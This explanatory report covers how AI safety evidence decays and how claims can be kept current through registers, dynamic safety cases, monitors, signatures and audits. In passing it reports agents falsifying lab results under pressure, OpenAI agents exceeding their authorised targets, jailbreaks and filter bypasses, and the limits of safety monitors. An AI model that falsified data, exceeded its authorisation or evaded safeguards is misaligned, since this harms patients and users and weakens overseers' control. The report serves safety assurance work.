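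An industry body could pay enough to hire people who would otherwise build models, and it could change its tests in weeks. It could also require every member to accept the same auditor access and publication rules, so that no company would look worse simply for being more open. But three founding developers would pay most of the AI body's bills and make most of the models it tested, whereas FINRA has thousands of members and no single firm could easily control it. The three developers might agree on a standard they all already met, or one that a smaller competitor couldn't afford to meet. Brundage and colleagues would give people from outside both the AI and auditing industries a large share of the seats on an oversight board, and would require the government to approve the body's standards.

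Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models instead. Rivals would have a strong incentive to find faults, but also to exaggerate them or learn each other's secrets. Curi reports that some people consider the plan unlikely because the companies compete so fiercely.

The government agency that supervises FINRA can reject FINRA's rules. A similar body for AI would have no such supervisor unless the federal government provided one, and the White House prefers that the industry regulate itself. One official told Curi that the top companies first "need to come to a consensus on what they want".

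## How safety evidence loses force over time

Even an auditor free of client influence examines a system only as it is at the time of the audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. The invented company's register entry expires on May 13, 2027, six months after the tests, but the evidence in it could become much weaker well before then.

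Safety evidence can lose force for five reasons. The company may change the system, its users and surroundings may change, attackers may learn new methods, the test may become less informative with repeated use, or an assumption behind the evidence may prove wrong. The company controls only some of these. For example, it knows when it updated its model, but it may not hear about a new attack for months.

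### New versions and new uses

Updates are the easiest cause to measure, because researchers can give an old and a new version the same test. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) contains 40 scenarios that pressure an AI agent to cheat. In one, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or rewrite the other patients' lab results. Each scenario comes in two wordings, and a panel of AI models judges whether the agent deliberately broke the rules.

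Li and colleagues tested models from nine product families and their predecessors on the same scenarios. The misconduct rate rose in four families and fell in five. Most of these changes could have been noise, but two of the increases were too large for that. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20. A customer that upgraded from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 but relied on its old test results would have understated the misconduct rate on these scenarios by a factor of more than three.

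An overall rate can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares harmful responses across eight model releases. For the GPT models, attacks succeeded 8% more often overall in the later release. Attacks that combined text with images succeeded 18% more often, while text-only attacks succeeded 4% less often, so a company that tested only text would have reported an improvement. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examines five updates within model families, plus one jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3, on six benchmarks. Updates could raise average accuracy and still break answers that had been right, and no single measure, such as the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which ones.

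A model can also behave differently when its task changes. In two of Li and colleagues' scenarios, the agent does almost the same work. It analyses experimental data, checks whether the results pass a statistical threshold and writes a report. The models cheated in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. Each figure is based on at most 24 runs, but the gap is far too big to be chance. If the hospitals bought the assistant to answer staff questions and later had it prepare figures for a funding application, they might learn little about the new task from the November tests.

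Some agents change without an update or a new job, because they store memories of earlier work. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) lists contaminated memory among the sources of evidence decay, and notes that many claims about agents depend on the path the agent took, not only on the latest request. The company tested its assistant in 3,000 new conversations, so none of those trials covered an assistant that had spent three months reading one hospital's email.

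### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks becomes less useful for testing models as developers train against it and attackers find new ones. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) compares old and new attacks on four generations of Google's Gemma models. An automated search generated attacks, kept those that worked and varied them, starting from scratch three times for each model. Attacks developed against other generations drew harmful content from Gemma 4 only 1.4% to 2.8% of the time, while those developed against Gemma 4 itself succeeded 12.3% of the time. Testing Gemma 4 only with attacks developed against its predecessors would therefore have understated the success rate of new attacks by a factor of four to nine.

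Three searches per model are too few for a precise estimate, and the 12.3% has a margin of about four percentage points either way. The study also compares different models rather than following one model through a year of attacks. The direction is still clear enough for the register entry. Security specialists wrote the bank of requests before November 9, so it contains nothing that attackers have invented since.

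### The coding test that wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. A model receives a description of a fault in open-source software and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. AI developers routinely reported their models' scores. The benchmark was also relevant to safety, because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks how well models can do software engineering by themselves.

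By early 2026, the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test explained the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as hidden tests that required a function name the problem never mentioned. These roughly 82 flawed problems made up 16% of the full set, so a model that had not seen the tests or solutions beforehand would have struggled to score much above 84%.

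The problems came from public code that developers also use for training, and some models had already been exposed to them. Every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce an original fix or details of a problem statement word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter recalled from the software's release notes.

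Broken tests make a model look less capable than it is, which is the dangerous error if a company is claiming that its model can't do something. Leaked answers make it look more capable. Readers can't tell from a single score how much each fault has affected it, so OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

The replacement benchmark also became unreliable, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of it. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that scores 80.3% on such a benchmark must have passed some of the broken tasks, either because it had seen them before or because their tests were loose enough to accept an incomplete fix.

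Other kinds of tests have the same problem. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated, meaning the top models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart reliably. This was true of 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the questions private gave no clear protection, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to tell whether privacy helps. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated.

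A saturated test provides little new information, though Akhtar and colleagues point out that it isn't necessarily a bad test, because the models may really have mastered the task. The company's own test is already saturated. It found no failures in 3,000 trials, so it can't detect an improvement, and it would detect a decline only if a new version of the system were noticeably worse.

### Failures that nobody had looked for

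Safety evidence can also lose force because people learn something new, even when neither the system nor the test has changed. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and that GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

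The new test undermined any earlier safety argument that assumed GPT-5.6 Sol would keep to its assigned target when the work got hard, however many other tests the model had passed. The model itself was no more dangerous than before. Astra's 0% is a good result, but OpenAI built the test around a failure it already knew about, and the next assumption to fail may be a different one.

Test-makers also assume that their answer keys are right. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, are only meaningful if the official answers are correct. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Expert mathematicians had written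 and vetted those problems, so a safety team should probably expect some mistakes in a question bank it put together in a few weeks.

### From 5% to 97.6% in fourteen months

Claims that AI cannot do something can become outdated especially quickly. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its original 50 problems by condensing weeks of research into questions whose answers a computer could check. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

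When Tier 4 of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to henry (2026), *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gives 6.3%, or three of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. On the revised Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2% and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

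The first and last of these scores come from different versions of the test, because the June revision corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. The revision can't explain much of the rise. Even if all 19 faulty problems had been impossible in 2025, three correct answers among the remaining 29 would have given a score of only about 10%.

Paid work shows a similar pattern. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The best score had therefore risen more than 16-fold in 13 months.

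Neither test measures a dangerous ability, and both rises came from new models replacing old ones. A claim that a particular model can't do something may stay true for years, while the same claim about all of a company's models may become false at the next release. An insurer whose yearly policy covers whichever model the company is selling should therefore worry about the second claim.

Even a claim about an unchanged model can fail if people find better ways to use it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) because they had increasingly been running out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total. The software around a model can matter much more than a second attempt.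 On ARC-AGI-3, a test built on abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organiser's standard software and 99.9% with an alternative set-up, according to an October 2026 report by EconoTimes. A developer that had tested only the standard set-up could have honestly but badly underestimated what Astra could do.

A safety case that rests on a model's inability no longer holds if the model gains that ability. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a developer justify how long it expects its case to remain valid, since some of the missing abilities, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, would make its product more useful.

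Epoch AI has already moved to a harder test. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gives models 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, and the four other models solved none. Given what happened to Tier 4, the figure may not still be low in a year.

### Slow fading and sudden failure

How soon should the company test again? Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, offer a simple sketch in which confidence fades at a constant proportional rate:

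$$C(t) = C_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

$C_0$ is the confidence that the evidence justified at the start, $t$ is the time since then and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. Confidence here means how well the evidence supports a decision, such as keeping the assistant on sale, and the company should fix in advance the lowest level it will accept. Suppose it starts at 0.95, will accept nothing below 0.80, and loses 5% of its confidence each month, so that $\lambda$ is 0.05. Renewal falls due when

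$$t = \frac{\ln(0.95/0.80)}{0.05} \approx 3.4 \text{ months}$$

The answer depends heavily on $\lambda$, which is assumed, not measured. At 0.02 the company could wait 8.6 months, but at 0.10 it could wait only 1.7. Srivastava and Sah call the curve illustrative rather than derived, and warn that real decay often comes in jumps. The formula also makes confidence fall towards zero, but they argue that it should fall to whatever it would have been without the evidence.

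*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) applies the same curve to certificates for AI agents. The curve falls fastest at the start and then slows. With the numbers above, confidence drops by 4.6 percentage points in the first month and by 2.7 in the twelfth. The paper justifies the curve on the ground that decay starts slowly and then accelerates, but that pattern would require a different formula.

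For most of the causes of decay, a model of sudden failure is more realistic. The evidence stays good until something disqualifies it, and then it stops counting. Suppose that disqualifying events for the hospital assistant arrive independently at these rates, all of them invented:

| Event | Assumed rate per month |
|---|---|
| The company changes the model, tools or filter | 0.40 |
| The hospitals put the assistant to a new use | 0.15 |
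| Someone finds a new way past the filter | 0.15 |
| The test questions leak, or turn out to contain serious errors | 0.05 |
| Research undermines an assumption behind the test | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **0.80** |

If $r$ is the total rate, the chance that nothing has happened by time $t$ is

$$P(\text{no event}) = e^{-rt}$$

At 0.8 events a month, the chance that the evidence is still valid is 45% after one month, 9% after three, and under 1% by the register's expiry date, six months after the tests. On these assumptions the expiry date hardly matters, because one of the validity conditions will almost certainly have failed first. If the company made no changes to its own system, the total rate would halve and the evidence would have a 30% chance of lasting three months.

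Real events probably aren't independent. A big launch can bring a new model, new tools, new users and new attackers in the same week. If events always came in pairs, 0.8 events a month would mean only 0.4 separate occasions a month, and the chance of getting through three months without one would again be 30%. Using only the total rate can therefore make evidence look more fragile than it is.

The two models agree for an outsider who can't see whether any disqualifying event has happened, if one such event would make the evidence worthless. The outsider's confidence should then follow the smooth curve exactly, with $\lambda$ equal to the rate of events. A $\lambda$ of 0.05 means one event every 20 months, which looks optimistic for a product that its developer updates every few weeks. An insider who checks the conditions and finds that they all still hold has no reason to lower their confidence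 below 0.95.

So a hospital and a developer can reasonably differ in how much they trust the same three-month-old test. Their confidence will match only if the developer tells its customers promptly when a condition fails. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes measuring "invalidation latency", which for the register would be the time between a condition failing and somebody marking the claim as unsupported. If a new attack appears on Monday and the entry still looks valid on Friday, the hospitals have relied for four days on evidence that no longer supports the claim.

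### What 3,000 clean trials are worth after an update

The register entry claims fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 and cites 3,000 trials without one. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

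For 3,000 trials the limit is about 0.1%, which only just supports the claim. But suppose the company updated its filter during the test week, after the first 2,400 trials. If only the 600 trials since the update count, the limit is 0.5%, five times what the company promised. An assistant that failed 4 times in 1,000 would have about a 9% chance of completing 600 trials without a failure. The company would need almost 2,400 more trials without a failure to support its claim again.

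The calculation is also valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Li and colleagues found no misconduct in 80 runs of Claude Opus 4.7, but those runs used two wordings of the same 40 scenarios, so they based their upper limit on 40 cases. This gave 8.81%, using a slightly stricter interval than the one above. Counting all 80 runs as independent would have roughly halved that figure without any new evidence. Similarly, if the company's specialists had written 300 attacks and reworded each ten times, it might be safer to count 300 trials, which would give a limit of about 1%.

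Discarding all 2,400 earlier trials may be excessive, because an update doesn't always affect what a test measured. *R-BED* (2026) describes a register in which each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on, such as the model, prompts, tools or data. When a component changes, only the evidence that depends on it needs a response, which ranges from noting the change to rerunning the test. If the company had redesigned only the page where hospitals pay their bills, all 3,000 trials would still count.

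A change to the filter is harder to assess because the test did depend on the filter. The old trials could still count if the company had added a second filter that can only block replies and changed nothing else, because blocking more replies can't turn a refusal into a useful answer for an attacker. If the company had replaced the old filter, as developers often do, this argument would fail because the new one might let through something the old one caught.

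The company could also compare the two versions directly. *RADE* (2026) defines behavioural drift as the share of requests on which a new version acts differently from the old one:

$$D = \Pr\left[g_{\text{old}}(x) \neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

Here $g$ records the type of outcome for a request $x$, such as answering or refusing. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old one's plus $D$, as long as $g$ correctly records which replies help an attacker. But finding no difference between the versions on 600 requests shows only that $D$ is probably below 0.5%, which is no tighter a bound than grading 600 new replies would give. The comparison becomes worthwhile when a program can run it on tens of thousands of requests that nobody has to grade by hand. *RADE* warns, though, that the statistic can't detect a change in what a reply contains if the type of outcome stays the same, so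 the program could miss a change that helps an attacker.

Comparing versions on new requests also requires the old version to still be running. The EU's ten-year retention rule for high-risk systems covers documents, and *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) points out that it doesn't require the exact model to remain available. An auditor who doubts an old result may therefore be unable to rerun the test, even with an excellent description of it.

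If the company has some reason to think the old trials still apply but can't prove it, it could count each of them as half a trial. The 2,400 old trials would then count as 1,200, making 1,800 with the new ones, and the upper limit would be 0.17%. The choice of one half is a judgement, but the claim would fail at almost any discount because 3,000 trials were barely enough to begin with. If the company had run 6,000 clean trials that week, with the update again four-fifths of the way through, the same discount would have left the equivalent of 3,600 trials and a limit of 0.08%, and the company could have kept its promise to the hospitals.

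## How safety claims can be kept current

Extra trials help keep a claim valid after an update only if somebody notices the update and redoes the calculation. To catch changes, Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, in depth once or twice a year, with an extra review after a release or serious incident. They would use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily, such as how a model behaves for its users.

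### Dates, events and monitors

| Cause of decay | Fixed date | Triggering event | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company changes its system | Catches it, perhaps months late | Catches it if staff log every change | Catches it only if behaviour visibly changes |
| Customers find new uses | Catches it if reviewers ask | Usually misses it | Catches it if the logs record what people ask for |
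| Attackers learn a new method | Catches it if testers have kept up | Catches it once somebody reports the attack | Misses attacks that the monitor can't recognise |
| The test wears out | Good chance of catching it | Catches a known leak, misses slow wear | Misses it |
| An assumption proves wrong | Good chance of catching it | Catches it after an incident or published finding | Usually misses it |

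Only the fixed review date works when nobody suspects a problem, but it is slow. At the hypothetical rate of 0.8 disqualifying events a month, almost five would occur between six-monthly reviews. A thorough review also takes time. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google limited its safety case to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The outside review took three months, so the case would have had only a month left even if the reviewers had started on the day it came out.

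Triggers are faster, and most statutory duties to update rely on them, but a company has to think of each trigger beforehand. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, criticise existing continuous assurance methods for missing changes of context that nobody specified. For instance, a hospital is unlikely to notify the company when its staff start using the assistant for a new job.

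Monitoring could reveal the new job within days, but it is a poor way to measure rare failures. If 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a prohibited cyberattack request, and the company checks a random 1,000 conversations a day, it would see one such request every ten days on average. Seeing 3,000 would take about 82 years, so the company still has to write its own test attacks.

A monitor can also detect a problem too late. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that evidence that an assumption held at one check doesn't establish that it held throughout the next action. If the company checks the assistant's permissions every ten minutes, an assistant that wrongly gains access to outside email could send hundreds of messages between checks. The company needs a check before each action that nobody can undo.

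### The dynamic safety case

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues wrote that researchers still needed to work out when and how to update a safety case after deployment. Cârlan and colleagues proposed an answer that year in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, which describes a system that partly automates revising a safety case as the AI changes. Lee and colleagues explain that the system connects claims to live measurements through "checkable safety arguments" and safety performance indicators.

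The indicators come from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Each is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim, and crossing the threshold means that the claim no longer holds. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, distinguish lagging indicators, such as accidents, from leading ones that give an early warning. For the hospital assistant, the process might go like this:

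1. The company links its claim about cyberattack requests to the 3,000 trials, and to the assumptions behind them, such as filter version 7.
2. It attaches two indicators. The lagging one counts confirmed cases of the assistant helping an attacker. The leading one measures how often the filter has to block a reply that the model should have refused to write, with a threshold of twice the November rate.
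3. In February, after a model update, the leading indicator crosses its threshold. The filter is still catching the bad replies, but it has more of them to catch.
4. Software follows the links to every claim that relies on the model's own refusals, including one about phishing emails. It leaves a claim about data storage alone.
5. Staff run the tests again. If the results are bad, they narrow the claim, perhaps to an assistant without the code sandbox, or withdraw it and tell the hospitals.

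Software can do much of the third and fourth steps, but the fifth needs new evidence. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that predict the results of their actions, found little direct evidence that anyone can automatically re-certify a system that keeps changing. It recommends giving an updated system limited authority at first while engineers watch how it behaves.

### Prototypes since 2024

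The most complete attempt at automation is the Composable Assurance Framework, which Xiaofei Zhao presented in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* at AAAI 2026, a major AI conference. It stores each claim as a machine-readable record of the property, a description, the metric, the result, the evidence and the context. As in the *R-BED* register, a change to one component affects only the claims that depend on it, but here software rechecks those claims.

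The demonstration uses a chatbot that answers from a collection of documents. The developer adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to 8,000 that are 95% accurate, and the framework calculates a new overall accuracy of 92%. Some weeks after launch, a check of 1,000 live queries finds that factual errors have risen from 2% to 5%. The engineers get an alert when the error rate reaches 3%, and the software reinstalls the previous version if the rate exceeds 4%.

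That automatic response might not help. Zhao suggests that errors rose because users had moved on to topics the documents didn't cover well, and there is no reason to think the previous version covered them better. The 92% is also an average over documents, so if most users asked about the new documents, the figure for them would be closer to 80%. Zhao offers the chatbot as a proof of concept and accepts that the framework works best with measurable evidence. For questions such as whether a system respects human values, he proposes a signed expert review, which the software can require but can't replace.

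Most monitors report only whether a system has broken a constraint, as *CUBICS* (2026) notes, and don't calculate how much confidence remains. Herd and Heinemann do calculate it, for software that detects traffic cones in a driving simulator. With $r$ successes and $s$ failures, they set

$$\text{belief} = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{disbelief} = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

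The software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 95.6%. Some uncertainty was then added by judgement, because it wasn't clear how good the data were.

With simple counting, a new failure barely lowers the belief that a claim is true. The assistant's 3,000 clean trials would give a belief of 99.93%, and one failure would lower it only to 99.90%. Herd and Heinemann therefore impose an immediate penalty when an indicator crosses its threshold. This makes sense if one successful attack means that many more will follow, though the result is no longer an ordinary probability. A company also has to compare the figure with what it promised. Five failures in 3,000 would still give a reassuring 99.8%, but that failure rate is well above a promised limit of 1 in 1,000.

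### Findings that retire themselves

Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should lapse when a validity condition fails, which means a person or program has to check the conditions. Some of these checks are easy to automate. The register lists filter version 7, so when the company installs version 8, a program can mark the claim as unsupported without waiting for a manager to agree.

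No program can check the condition "no known method of getting past the filter". The company could require a named person to sign it every week, and have the register change it to "unknown" if nobody signs. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* recommends a separate status for missing or stale evidence, because an absence of alarms doesn't prove that a condition holds. The fallback also shouldn't depend on whatever has just failed. If an attacker gets past the filter, the company could switch off the code sandbox until it has tested a repair, rather than rely on a stricter setting of the same filter.

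The difficult part is deciding which changes matter. Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors about upcoming changes, but they also caution auditors against overreacting and acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new certification. If every change required one, the assistant would almost never have a valid claim, but a company deciding alone would be tempted to call every change minor. The auditor could reduce that temptation by listing which kinds of change are minor before the company knows what its next update will contain.

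### Keeping a file of doubts

A validity condition covers a doubt that someone can write as a rule. Safety engineers use the broader term "defeater" for any reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the reasoning that connects them. In an example from Gohar and colleagues, the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind has the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

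The DeepMind safety case shows how much a defeater can matter. Google argued that a misaligned model would need, among other things, the stealth of a top human expert to cause severe harm. The outside reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. Google had listed some defeaters itself, but it did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

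After reviewing 46 papers, Gohar and colleagues drew up 16 criteria for recording a defeater. For the hospital assistant, an entry might record that on January 12 an outside tester got past filter version 7 by splitting an attack into twenty steps. It would include the tester's method and expertise, the severity, the repair and its limits, the remaining risk, and the event that should prompt another review. It would also keep the arguments on both sides, even if the company rejected the objection, so that a new employee could understand the decision. Gohar and colleagues have tried the format on two systems but haven't yet studied whether it helps the people who use it.

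### Hashes, signatures and sealed hardware

A company under pressure may be tempted to edit its register, so outsiders need ways to detect changes. The simplest is a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model's weights almost certainly changes the hash, so a hash identifies a version much better than a product name does. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) found that even the "system fingerprints" attached to models' replies can be the same for different model names.

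An auditor can add a digital signature, which lets anyone check who signed a result and whether it has changed since. A trusted outside service should supply the date, since a company could set its own clock back. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so if a company alters an old entry, the hashes no longer match. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a system that records every update to a model this way. The company could still hide the change by recomputing all the later hashes, unless an outsider keeps a copy of the latest one. It could also leave an embarrassing event out of the log from the start.

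Secure hardware can also certify how a result was produced. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which the developer sends an encrypted model, and the auditor an encrypted test, to a sealed part of a computer that neither can look inside. The hardware runs the test and publishes a signed statement that ties the hashes of the model, test code and data to the result. Customers can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested. According to *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a user checks such a statement by verifying the chip maker's signature, comparing the software's measurements with the expected ones, and looking for a random number they supplied, which proves that the statement is fresh.

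Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of a small Llama model on Amazon's cloud. They give the cost as 21.7 times that of running a model on graphics processors, but their own prices ($5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) make it about 48 times. The prototype was also slow, and one machine would need almost 19 days to run the assistant's 3,000 trials if each used 1,000 tokens. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to cut the extra cost to as little as five times. Everyone still has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the main AI services of Google's and Amazon's clouds don't yet let customers verify a model's answers this way.

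These tools can prove that a particular model produced a particular result on a particular test and that nobody has altered the record, but not that the test was any good. If a grading program only looks for apologies, its results can be signed and tamper-evident but still worthless. The tools also don't stop a company from running a good test repeatedly and publishing only the best result. An assistant that fails 1 in 1,000 requests has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-trial test in one attempt, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The company should therefore have to log each run before it starts.

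### Seventy-eight thousand trials a year

If the company updates the assistant every two weeks and repeats all 3,000 trials each time, it will run 78,000 trials a year. Two people grade every reply. If each needs two minutes and costs $60 an hour, grading costs $4 per trial.

The company could save money by arguing that some updates can't affect the result. Suppose 20 of the 26 updates change only things like billing pages. For each of these, an engineer spends $800 worth of time writing the argument, and the company runs 300 trials in case the engineer is wrong. It runs the full test on the other six. Or the company could promise only that the assistant complies with fewer than 1 in 100 prohibited requests, which 300 trials without a failure can support.

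| Choice | Trials a year | Cost a year | What the hospitals get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test after every update | 78,000 | $312,000 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000, tested for each version |
| Six full tests, plus 20 small tests with arguments | 24,000 | $112,000 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000, if the arguments are right |
| Weaker claim, small test every time | 7,800 | $31,200 | Fewer than 1 in 100, tested for each version |

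The second choice looks best for most companies, but the small tests offer weak protection. If an engineer wrongly dismissed an update that raised the failure rate to 3 in 1,000, the assistant would still have a 41% chance of passing 300 trials. An auditor could pick two of the 20 "irrelevant" updates at random and order full tests of them. This would cost an extra $21,600 a year and give the engineers a reason to be careful.

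The company should compare each version with its original promise as well as with the version before. Lee and colleagues suggest supporting a claim that a system remains safe after an update partly by finding no statistically significant decline from the previous version or an alternative system. But small tests can miss small declines, which add up over many updates. If every update raised the failure rate by 5%, no single comparison would be likely to detect the increase, yet the rate would be about 3.6 times as high after 26 updates.

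Full testing can also make the company lose a true claim. If the assistant failed only 1 in 10,000 requests, a tenth of the promised rate, it would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 trials. Under the register's rule, the company would therefore lose its claim about seven times a year. Allowing one failure in 4,750 trials would give the hospitals the same protection and cut the chance of losing a true claim to about 8%, but full testing would then cost $494,000 a year. The company could also release ordinary updates monthly and keep the fortnightly schedule for urgent security fixes.

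### Alerts that nobody reads

One reasonable objection is that nobody would read the document, however current it was. Safety engineers have had this problem for decades. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2008 complaint about safety cases becoming "shelf-ware", and automation could make the problem worse by adding alerts. If the chatbot's true error rate stayed at 2%, a random sample of 1,000 answers would still reach the 3% limit about 2% of the time. Daily samples would therefore produce about seven false alarms a year. A company with 50 such indicators would get about one false alarm a day, and its staff would soon learn to dismiss the alerts.

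Monitoring fewer indicators would help keep safety claims current. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper about robots, recommends that every monitored condition have a threshold, a required response, a deadline and someone with the authority to resolve it. If a company can't name the response or the person, it should probably delete the indicator. It could also have the register block a release while an important claim is unsupported, as Zhao's framework does, because product managers will read an entry that can delay their launch. They will also press for looser thresholds, so someone outside the product team should have to approve any change to a threshold.

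Dykstra suggests testing whether an organisation keeps its safety claims current by deliberately introducing changes, such as a different tool permission or a missing log, and timing how long the organisation takes to identify the affected claims. For the hospital assistant, an auditor could do this on a test copy without telling the staff who maintain the register. If the register still listed an affected claim as valid a month later, the hospitals would have good reason to doubt the other entries too.

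## What heavily and lightly regulated industries do

If the auditor's drill showed that the hospital assistant's register was a month out of date, the hospitals could complain, but the company could keep selling the assistant. An airline would have to ground an aircraft that was a month overdue for a required inspection. Both companies owe someone an accurate record, but only the airline answers to a regulator that approved the product and can withdraw that approval.

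The table compares five products, roughly from the most to the least regulated. All but the reactor are American.

| | Nuclear reactor | Airliner | High-risk medical device | Driverless car | Wellness chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines "safe"? | Regulator sets goals; operator proposes how to meet them | Regulator, in detailed rules | Regulator, for a stated medical use | Regulator for the vehicle; mostly the maker for the driving | The maker |
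| Who must be convinced before use? | Regulator | Regulator, partly through the maker's own staff | Regulator | No federal official; some states require a permit | Nobody |
| What does the company file? | A full safety analysis | Designs, analyses and test results | Test results, usually including clinical data | Crash reports, and answers if the regulator asks | Usually nothing |
| Who checks? | Resident or visiting inspectors | Regulator and authorised company staff | Reviewers before sale, inspectors after | Regulator, after sale | Courts and state lawyers, after complaints |
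| What reopens approval? | A modification, an incident or a periodic review | A design change or a defect | A significant change or new evidence of harm | A suspected defect or breach starts an investigation | A medical claim can turn it into a device |
| Who can halt use? | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator | Regulator, by recall; states, by suspending permits | A court or the maker |

### A reactor's ten-year review

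A nuclear operator has to satisfy its regulator before starting a reactor, and in many countries it examines the whole plant again about every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide to these reviews is *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). A draft replacement, *Periodic Safety Review of Nuclear Power Plants*, sets out the procedure. The operator first agrees with the regulator on the scope, timing and standards. It then reviews 14 "safety factors", including the plant's design, ageing parts, staff and emergency plans. Finally, it combines the findings into one assessment and plans the repairs. The whole process should take no more than three years.

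The operator compares the nuclear plant with today's standards, even if it met every rule when it was built. This matters because about a third of the reactors operating worldwide in August 2024 had run for more than 40 years (IAEA, 2024). In 2021, for example, the French regulator set out the improvements that the country's 32 oldest reactors would need in order to run beyond 40 years.

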